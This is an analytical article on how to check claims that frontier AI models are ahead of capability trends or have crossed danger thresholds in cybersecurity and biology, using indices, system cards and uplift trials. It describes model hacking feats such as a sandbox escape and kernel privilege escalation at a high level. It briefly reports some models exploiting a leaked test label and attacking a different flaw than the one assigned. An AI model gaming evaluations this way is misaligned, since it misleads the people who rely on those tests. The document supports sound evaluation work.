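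These scores are comparable only within the same edition of the index, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them as new results arrive. By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) were giving Fable 5.1 a general score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Comparing that figure with its earlier software score of 167 would wrongly suggest that most of its lead in programming had disappeared.

Some gaps last several generations. According to Epoch AI, most generations of Claude models have done better at software engineering than their general scores would suggest. They have also tended to do worse at mathematics, although Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general scores. OpenAI's relative weakness in programming also appears outside the ECI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, biology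 and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the reviewers called it bad at software engineering.

A lead of a few months in one domain can carry a model over a threshold earlier than its general score would suggest. But the models with these leads were also at or near the top of the general index. So was Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. A company's flagship that was exceptional at hacking but mediocre in general would be a new kind of case.

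### Cheaper and faster models

A model can cross a fixed threshold without being exceptional at anything. As the leading models improve, cheaper models reach the level that counted as dangerous a few months earlier.

A clear example is GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026 as the latest in a line of models designed to answer quickly, with little reasoning beforehand. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), it was the first Instant model OpenAI treated as High in either cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI had better models in both fields. The full GPT-5.5, which OpenAI already treated as High in biology, was better at hacking.

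OpenAI based the cybersecurity rating on three sets of tests: capture-the-flag exercises, attacks on flawed web applications, and 13 simulated network break-ins. A model passed a break-in scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Break-in scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 9 of 13 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 10 of 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 of 13 |

Instant also fell between the other two models on the other two sets of tests. OpenAI rated it High because it concluded that Instant closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model already rated High. OpenAI says that excelling on all three sets is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests lack the defences and clutter of real networks. Instant was weak on long tasks and failed one basic scenario that both other models had passed.

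To find the model's maximum hacking ability, OpenAI tested it at a setting called "xhigh", which lets it reason at length, but released it at a low setting. Testing at xhigh is a sensible way to check for a threshold, but a headline saying that ChatGPT's quick model had become a dangerous hacker would have misdescribed what ordinary users received.

The evidence on biology was weaker. Instant beat the median expert on a test of virology troubleshooting, as did every other model compared. It scored below the other models and the expert baseline on a test built from unpublished laboratory procedures, and it also fell short of experts on questions about published procedures. The biology rating looks more like a precaution than a finding that the model could give a novice meaningful help with a weapon.

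By July, the High rating in both fields had spread to all three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A month later, Johnson's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models while the most advanced ones got the headlines.

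Whether hacking ability runs ahead of general ability matters more for models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot withdraw them or watch how people use them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the best of these, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, with the leading closed models. AISI's July study had found a similar lag of four to seven months. The lag in general ability was smaller, averaging about four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The cyber and general measurements cover different periods, but they suggest that downloadable models are, if anything, unusually bad at hacking for their general level.

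GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the leading models in hacking but still good enough to do harm. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which it used security fixes that had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use the browser. The leading models could probably do this months earlier, but now anyone could run a model with this ability.

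### Models trained further in one field

A company can also train a general model further on a single subject. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology, to a restricted group of research organisations. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's abilities outside biology as comparable to GPT-5.5's, so the two models would probably score close together on a general index.

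Extra training improved Rosalind's performance in biology, but not dramatically. Rosalind scored 63.2% on a private test of laboratory work, while GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Rosalind also matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of the tests OpenAI uses to assess biological danger. It did worse on some of those tests than GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the general model that uses roughly ten times as much computing per answer. OpenAI had not trained Rosalind specifically on virology or the making of biological threats. It rated Rosalind High but not Critical, the same as GPT-5.5.

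The larger change was in which requests the model would answer. GPT-5.5 refuses many advanced biology questions, whereas OpenAI trained Rosalind to answer them and to refuse only plainly malicious requests. To prevent misuse, OpenAI relied mainly on vetting customers. For someone who got past the vetting, Rosalind could be more dangerous than GPT-5.5 mostly because it refused less. Neither a general benchmark nor a comparison of the two models' underlying ability would detect that difference.

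Specialised training does not always give a model a clear lead, even in its chosen field. GPT-5.3-Codex, from OpenAI's line of coding models, passed ten of the 13 break-in scenarios in the Instant system card, and the later general model GPT-5.4 Thinking passed nine, a difference that could easily be luck.

Further training can therefore make a model newly dangerous in one field while its general ability remains ordinary, but Rosalind does not prove that this has happened. It would be most likely in a model that started just below a threshold and was then trained in the skills that the threshold describes.

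### Narrow scientific models

The gap can be widest in systems that do only one thing. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot answer a history question or write a program. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own domain. AlphaFold would not get a score, because the index requires results from at least four of its benchmarks, and nearly all the benchmarks it uses are for language models. If a similar tool made a dangerous piece of biological work much easier, a chart of general AI progress would not show the change.

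A tool outside the index may have superhuman skill at a narrow task, but that skill alone is weak evidence of a crossed danger threshold. Most harmful projects in biology would take many steps, and a tool that does one step very well helps only if that step was the obstacle. Most such tools also need a user who knows what to ask for and how to test the result in a laboratory.

General models can supply some of the missing knowledge. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists say they now use language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. A language model that can choose a specialised tool, run it and interpret the output could help a less expert user through several steps, even if its knowledge of biology were ordinary. Neither the language model's general score nor the tool's accuracy would measure what the two can do together.

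OpenAI's tests of Rosalind partly measured this. In one, the model received AlphaFold's predictions for several similar proteins and had to work out which would function, something it could not tell from the predictions alone. In another, it competed with a simple, freely available program at designing DNA sequences. OpenAI had decided in advance that winning 80% of the time would indicate significant ability, and Rosalind fell well short.

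## Checking whether a model is on trend

Anyone who has the scores of earlier models can check a trend claim in seven steps:

1. Choose a measure of ability.
2. Choose the earlier models to compare with, either one company's or the best from any company.
3. Choose a baseline period and fit a line to the scores within it.
4. Extend the line to the new model's release date.
5. Measure the gap between the model's score and the line, in points and then in months.
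6. State how uncertain the gap is.
7. Check whether the tests were hard enough for the model, and which version of it the testers had.

These steps put Claude Mythos Preview about five months ahead of the trend in the general ability of Anthropic's models, and about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. Both figures have wide margins of error, and a different choice at almost any step would change them.

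### The measure

The usual measure of general ability is the public ECI, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It uses Epoch AI's method and adds Anthropic's test results to Epoch AI's data, so it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

Two models can get comparable scores without taking the same tests, as long as a chain of shared tests connects them. In the AECI, few tests connect Anthropic's internal results to other companies' scores. An error in those few tests could move all the Claude scores up or down together, which would distort comparisons with rivals but not comparisons between Claude models. The AECI is therefore a reasonable way to check whether Anthropic's progress has sped up, but it is poor evidence of whether the company has overtaken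 OpenAI. Anthropic also warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

The meaning of a domain index depends on what its tests cover. The version of the Cyber-ECI that Epoch AI published in June 2026 used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a flaw. "Seven months ahead in hacking" therefore mostly means seven months ahead in writing exploits. Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so the rise may reflect spending more than ability.

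### The comparison series

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, shows how much the choice of earlier models matters. In the system card, Anthropic put Opus 4.7 about one point above the line through the company's own record-setting models. The blogger thezvi described it in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* as "almost exactly on the line".

On the public index, the same model was behind. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives it a score of 157, compared with 160 for a model that OpenAI had released six weeks earlier. The line that Epoch AI fitted to the industry's record-setting models stood at almost 160 in mid-April, so Opus 4.7 was about three points below it, or two to three months behind. (This is a rough figure, because the line and the score come from different editions of the index.)

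Opus 4.7 was both on trend for Anthropic and behind the trend for the industry's best models. An industry trend line drawn only through record-setting models will have most new models below it, since most releases don't set a record. Opus 4.7 ranked third when it came out, which is little evidence that progress had slowed.

### The baseline

In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic fitted its line to eight models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 AECI points a year. Anthropic used each model's best-scoring configuration and left out any model that did not beat all its predecessors.

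The baseline has to include only models released before the one being checked, because an unusual model at the end of a series pulls the line towards itself. Suppose nine models come out at even intervals, and the ninth scores 5.8 points above the line fitted to the first eight. Fitting the line to all nine reduces the gap to 3.6 points and the apparent lead from five months to three.

The length and timing of the baseline can matter even more. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizon for hacking tasks, the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

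A model's time horizon might be six times as long as that of the best model a year earlier. With the February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, a sixfold increase takes about twelve months, so the model is on trend. With the November estimate of 8 months, the same increase should take almost 21 months, so the model is nearly nine months ahead. A writer still using the November estimate could have announced a break in the trend when the model was on trend by the February estimate.

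AISI also checked whether its estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This test is simple to repeat, and a trend that depends on one model would be a poor basis for a claim.

### The gap in points and months

Extending Anthropic's line to April 7, 2026 gives the score that the company's past pace would have predicted for that day. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points more. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line on its own release date. To convert points to months, divide by the yearly slope and multiply by twelve:

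| Model | Points above the line | Calculation | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.8 | 5.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 ÷ 13.6 × 12 | 0.9 |

A lead of 5.1 months means the old trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score around September 10, 2026. Giving that date is probably the clearest way to explain the lead to a reader who has never seen the index.

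The result depends on which date counts as the model's arrival. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The trend line was 1.6 points lower then, so a model with the same score would have been six and a half months ahead. The early version was probably weaker than the final one, so six and a half months is an upper estimate. Public release dates are easier to check and provide the same standard for every company, but they also depend on how long a company spends on safety tests or waits for a rival.

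### Eight months in two, or five months ahead

In its April card, Anthropic reported a slope ratio for Mythos Preview rather than a lead in months. A slope ratio is the pace of progress after a chosen date, called the breakpoint, divided by the pace before it. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio was lowest, at 1.86, with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, where the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. It was highest, at 4.3, with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, where the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

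The range is wide because the same jump looks steeper when it is spread over less time. Suppose the model at the breakpoint was exactly on the line. The new model arrives m months later and is L months ahead of the line. The company has then made m + L months of progress in m months, so

slope ratio = (m + L) / m = 1 + L/m

For a lead of 5.1 months, this gives:

| Breakpoint | Months before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio from the formula | Anthropic's figure |
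|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.86 |
| A model released a year before | 12 | 1.4 | none |

The formula is approximate because Anthropic fitted each part of the line to its data instead of assuming the breakpoint model was exactly on trend. But it accounts for most of the spread. It also shows that the ratio depends on the release schedule. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the lead would have been about three months and the ratio from Opus 4.6 would have been 1.8.

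A ratio of 4.3 over two months means between eight and nine months of progress in two months. The same model can also be "five months ahead of trend", because the ratio is measured from Opus 4.6 and the lead is measured from the trend line. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, a model released two months later and five months ahead of the line is seven months of progress beyond Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was one month behind the line, the difference is eight months.

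"Eight months in two" is the more misleading phrase because it sounds like a speed that will last, and the fourfold pace did not. At 67.4 points a year, Anthropic would have gained almost 12 more points by June 9, when it released Claude Mythos 5. Mythos Preview had scored about 161, judging from the chart in its system card, so at that pace Mythos 5 would have scored about 173. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, published in July, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4. Anthropic had recalculated the index in the meantime, but that probably doesn't explain such a large shortfall.

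It is harder to say whether Anthropic returned to its old pace or settled at a somewhat faster one. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the old trend line. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above it, at 162.1, but Anthropic did not take this as a sign of further acceleration. Either one large jump followed by the old pace or a modestly faster pace would put later models above the old line for a while. We would need several more record-setting models to tell which happened.

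Anthropic also tested whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at release, by refitting the whole index at each past release date with only the data available at the time. The company describes this check in the April card but gives no figures from it. The check is worth copying because a method that finds a break at every launch can't be used to judge any single launch.

### How uncertain the gap is

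Anthropic estimates the uncertainty of an AECI score by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reporting the range that contains 95% of the results. For Opus 5, the range is 158.0 to 167.3. Its width of 9.3 points equals about eight months of progress at the old pace.

Anthropic describes the error bars on Mythos Preview as "quite large". If they were like those on Mythos 5, about four points either way, the gap of 5.8 points could be between about 1.8 and 9.8 points, which is a lead of a month and a half to eight and a half months. Mythos Preview would still be above trend, but the size of its lead would be very uncertain. Opus 4.7's lead of one point would be well within the margin, so it is right to call it "on trend". This calculation leaves out the uncertainty of the trend line, which is based on only eight models.

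Testing random subsets of the benchmarks also cannot correct the bias if the full collection favors one model. Anthropic calls the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It used 25 benchmarks for earlier launches and 11 to score Claude Opus 4.8. On the smaller set, Mythos Preview scored 158.3, nearly three points lower than in April, although the model had not changed.

The gap between the models barely changed. Mythos Preview was 4.2 points above Opus 4.7 on the smaller set, and the figures in the Opus 4.7 card imply a gap of about 4.5. Comparing a score from one edition of an index with a trend line from another can therefore make the estimated lead wrong by months.

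On the Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the hacking trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Neither interval includes zero, so both models were probably above trend.

The two intervals overlap from three to five months, but this is weak evidence that the models were equally good. Epoch AI measured both leads from the same line, so an error in the line would shift both in the same direction. Results from tests run on both models are better evidence of which was stronger.

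### Saturated tests and an early checkpoint

A month after Mythos Preview was announced, its lead in hacking seemed to be gone. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step simulated attack and done better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to match the model.

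Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models looked so similar. One is that AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic released a stronger version to its partners in April, so people who called the two models equal were right only about the early checkpoint.

In AISI's later results on the 32-step attack, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. This is weak evidence of a difference. If two models were equally good and succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which GPT-5.5 never did. The case that Mythos Preview was much stronger rests mainly on harder tests of exploit writing.

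The second reason is saturation, the point at which models score so near a test's maximum that it no longer tells them apart. Many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were close to it. The same problem appears when one compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8, using the results that Anthropic published for both with safeguards off:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
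|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduces a described flaw at the first attempt | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: average number of attack capabilities achieved, out of 16 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produce a full working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits, on about 830 targets | 0 | 12 |

Mythos Preview succeeded eight times as often on the Firefox test, although the models looked almost equal on CyberGym. By July, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its system cards because it considered the benchmark saturated.

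The highest achievable score on CyberGym is below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of its task descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so it treats 95% as a perfect score and suspects that even this is too high. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, the creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum. A model that scored 60% there would have almost no room to improve, even though it would appear to have plenty.

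Saturation makes the measured lead too small and widens the interval. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview. If a model passes nearly everything, its results show that it is above a certain level but not how far above. The few hard benchmarks then determine most of the score, and choosing different ones could change it by several points.

### When the tasks are too short

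Time horizons have the same limit. The best-known measurements are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR has AI models attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, six times each. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, which fall as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

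If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve passes 50% somewhere beyond them, at a point that depends on the curve's assumed shape and a handful of results. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR too had tested the early version of the model, so its figure is not a measurement of the version Anthropic's partners received.

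AISI's hacking tasks are shorter still. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit partly because models succeed so often without it that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. It allows up to 40 times as many tokens in its simulated attacks.

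The trend in AISI's data therefore shows what models can do on a small budget. It is still useful for comparing one model with the next, but it understates what a well-funded attacker could do. For the strongest models, the data provide only a lower bound. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were clearly above the earlier trend, but AISI's tasks could not measure how far above.

METR's data give some independent support for AISI's estimate. Using those data, AISI calculated that time horizons for software tasks, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time only slightly, to 4.0 months. The two organisations test related skills on different tasks, but both depend on similar guesses about how long experts take. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied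 on estimates for the rest.

### The objection that an index has no natural unit

An ECI point does not correspond to anything outside the index. Doubling every capability and difficulty in the index's formula and halving every slope would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, but it would put Mythos Preview 11.6 points above the line. Anthropic fixes its scale partly by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at an arbitrary 130.

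The objection is a good reason not to report a gap in points alone, but it matters less for a gap in months. Doubling the scale doubles both the gap and the yearly slope, so the 5.1-month lead and the slope ratio stay the same.

The objection is harder to answer if the index is stretched unevenly. On a scale where a model's value doubles with every 13.6 AECI points, models would keep the same order, but Anthropic's straight line would curve upwards and its ordinary progress would look like constant acceleration. The test results don't show which scale is the true one, so a statement that progress has sped up always assumes a scale on which the earlier progress was steady.

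It is reasonable to assume that the old trend would have continued for a few more months, because the line has fitted past models well. "The old trend would have reached this score in September" is a safer statement than "progress was four times as fast", because it requires only a short extension of the trend, whereas the claim about speed depends on what counts as an equal amount of progress. Neither the date nor the multiple measures how much more harm a model can do.

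Time horizons are measured in hours of expert work, a unit that people understand, but METR warns against taking them too literally. Its experts have little background on each task, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Even among tasks of the same length, a model's success rate can vary widely around the 50% average that defines its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

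### The models of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter gave the model an ECI score of 174, five points above the previous record, and reported that the model had beaten the earlier trend. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, reaches about 168 on November 9. Fable 5.2 was six points above that, or about five months ahead of the trend. If the top of the 90% band rose at the same pace as the line, it would be between 173 and 174 on that date, so Fable 5.2 was just outside the band.

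A change of edition could remove much of that lead. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in an early reading to 169 in the November newsletter. If the whole upper end of the scale rose by three points over those two months, Fable 5.2 was only about three points above the old line, which is a lead of less than three months and inside the band. Epoch AI's page on Opus 4.7 lists the best score as 173, which would already put the record-holder just inside the band. Refitting the line to the older models' scores from the November edition would settle the matter. Until someone publishes that comparison, "above trend, by roughly three to five months" is about as precise as we can be with these figures.

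Two companies reaching the same level within days makes it less likely that one lucky model explains the result. But two models are too few to show that the trend has become faster.

Hard tests are also running out again. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, Opus 4.7 scored 32% and the strongest of the other spring models on its Epoch AI page scored 59%. The best score is now 100%. In hacking, Zero Energy can now tell the two Astra models apart only by the cost and time of their runs. METR's list of measurements ends in May with the early Mythos Preview, so it covers neither of the November models.

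## Checking whether a danger threshold has been crossed

A threshold claim has to be checked against a definition, not a trend line. The check has six steps:

1. Find the threshold's exact wording, in the version of the framework in force when the company made the claim.
2. Work out who could do what harm with a model that met the definition.
3. Ask what evidence could rule the ability in or out.
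4. Check whether the testers brought out the model's full ability, and which people they compared it with.
5. Separate the test results from the expert judgement built on them.
6. Ask whether an earlier model had already crossed the threshold.

The result is one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | The model failed at something that any model with the dangerous ability could do | OpenAI's models of April 2025, at the Critical level in cybersecurity |
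| Judged not crossed | The tests leave room for doubt, but the assessors conclude that the model lacks the ability | Claude Mythos 5, at Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| Cannot be ruled out | The assessors are not willing to conclude that the model lacks the ability, or that it has it | GPT-6 Astra in early August 2026, at the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| Judged crossed | The assessors conclude that the model has the ability | GPT-6 Astra from September 1, 2026, at the same level |

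The first example is partly an inference. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no models with Critical capabilities, and until that month no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises.

Each status applies to one model and one threshold. It describes a finding, not a decision about release. A precautionary designation normally means "cannot be ruled out". Reporting it as "judged crossed" is probably the easiest mistake to make with a threshold claim.

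### What tests can rule in or out

Rule-out evidence is failure at a task that any model with the dangerous ability could do, while rule-in evidence is success at a task that only a model with the ability could do. Most dangerous-capability evaluations can supply only rule-out evidence, because they test one of the many skills that an attack or a weapon would require. If a model passes such a test, the possibility that it has crossed the threshold can no longer be ruled out, but the test doesn't show that it has.

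In a task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, people or models study measurements of RNA sequences and then design better ones. On average, Claude Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had tried it. Anthropic describes the test as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences. This score removed one reason to think the model could not help with a new weapon, but it did not show that anyone could make one.

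Rule-out tests stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks, and it could rule out automated AI research only if the models failed them. By April 2026, its newest models were beating the best human results on all of them. Anthropic now puts less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out", and admits that its conclusions increasingly depend on "subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results".

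OpenAI uses the word "threshold" in two senses, which can cause confusion. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can recommend treating the capability threshold as crossed, conclude that it was not crossed, or ask for closer study, such as laboratory work or testing by outside experts. OpenAI says the decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A model can therefore score above the indicative threshold on a biology test without having crossed the capability threshold for biology.

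Failing a test is good evidence that a model hasn't crossed a danger threshold only if the testers used prompts, tools and a computing budget that bring out the model's full ability, which is called good elicitation. OpenAI tries to test each model at its highest settings, with the best available tools and in a version that rarely refuses. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

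### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with no human involved, it can build working zero-day attacks "of all severity levels" on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. "Hardened" means protected by strong security measures.

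On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. It had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. The wording of the two conditions had not changed. OpenAI attributed the new status to more evidence and additional evaluations, but it had named no tests in August and did not date the ones it described in September.

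Astra's most quotable result, a score of 100% on ExploitBench, was among the least informative. The benchmark tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It supplies a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so even a perfect score cannot show that a model finds unknown flaws. Astra may also have learned about some of the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and attacked that instead.

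OpenAI then built a version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program much more often than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in doing so. Another internal test consisted almost entirely of unknown flaws in software resembling OpenAI's own systems. Astra succeeded on 10 of its 22 targets and Sol on one.

Two tests on real, widely used products, a browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system, provided the evidence closest to the wording of the first condition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser that escaped its sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of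 the computer. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. That took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

These results fit most of the first condition, since the systems were real and hardened and the model worked almost entirely alone. The evidence for "many" systems and "all severity levels" is weaker, because OpenAI describes only two expert-led tests and withholds the product names until the makers have had time to fix the flaws.

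Irregular also found a large improvement but reached a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. The success rate on the "Hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" ones. Irregular reported that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular also saw Astra break into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but with the content sandbox switched off.

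The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular used different targets and gave the model no access to the public internet. A verified success also counts for more than a failure under different conditions when the claim is that a model *can* do something. But "many" requires more than one or two successes, and the model's failures in Irregular's tests are a good reason to doubt that it meets that requirement. "Judged crossed" is therefore a more accurate status than "proved to have crossed", since OpenAI made a reasonable judgement from strong but incomplete evidence.

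AISI's Zero Energy test, in which Astra received only an objective, provided better evidence for the second condition three months later, too late to influence OpenAI's decision.

### The same model in biology

In biology, Astra's status is "cannot be ruled out" at OpenAI's High level and "judged not crossed" at Critical. The High level concerns a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for such a person is practical laboratory skill, so it used four tests of solving laboratory problems:

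| Subject of the test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, some questions with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Knowledge usually gained by experience | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The thresholds are based on how human experts did on the same tests. For three of the tests, the threshold is the score needed to place in the top fifth of the experts who took that test. For the test of experience, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. The groups of experts were small. Only 12 people set the threshold for the test on unpublished procedures, so two or three unusually good or bad performers could have moved it noticeably.

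Refusals also affect the result, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI counted refusals as correct to get an upper limit on its ability. On the test of experience, Astra was above the threshold only because of this adjustment. OpenAI warns that some reported scores jumped mostly because Astra refused more often. Anyone who plotted the adjusted scores over time could mistake better safety training for a large increase in dangerous ability.

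Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, two of which may be saturated. OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and said that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

The Critical level concerns an expert developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a model completing the whole process without a person. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra fell short on all of them. On one, which involved predicting how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals, the best Astra version scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. But OpenAI calls its new thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so "judged not crossed" describes the results more accurately than "ruled out".

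Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to biology. OpenAI retired an older test in which a model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from five candidates. The test was meant to hide the fact that each set contained only one real binder, but some interim versions inferred this from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". With that information, a model could get about 20% right by guessing, and the indicative threshold was only 30%.

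### Claude Mythos Preview and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and to use it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and under the definition in use in April 2026, a model reached it if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

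Anthropic admitted that under "a very literal reading" of "significantly help", Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed the CB-2 threshold, because they make almost any researcher more productive. Anthropic meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert. It assessed Mythos Preview by that standard and said that it would probably revise the wording.

More than a dozen experts then explored whether the model could help someone plan a catastrophic attack. They rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 was like advice from a world-leading expert. Anthropic had decided that a median rating of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. The sign for CB-2 would be a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three. The median was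 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work.

| Who wrote the procedure | Procedures | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
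| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
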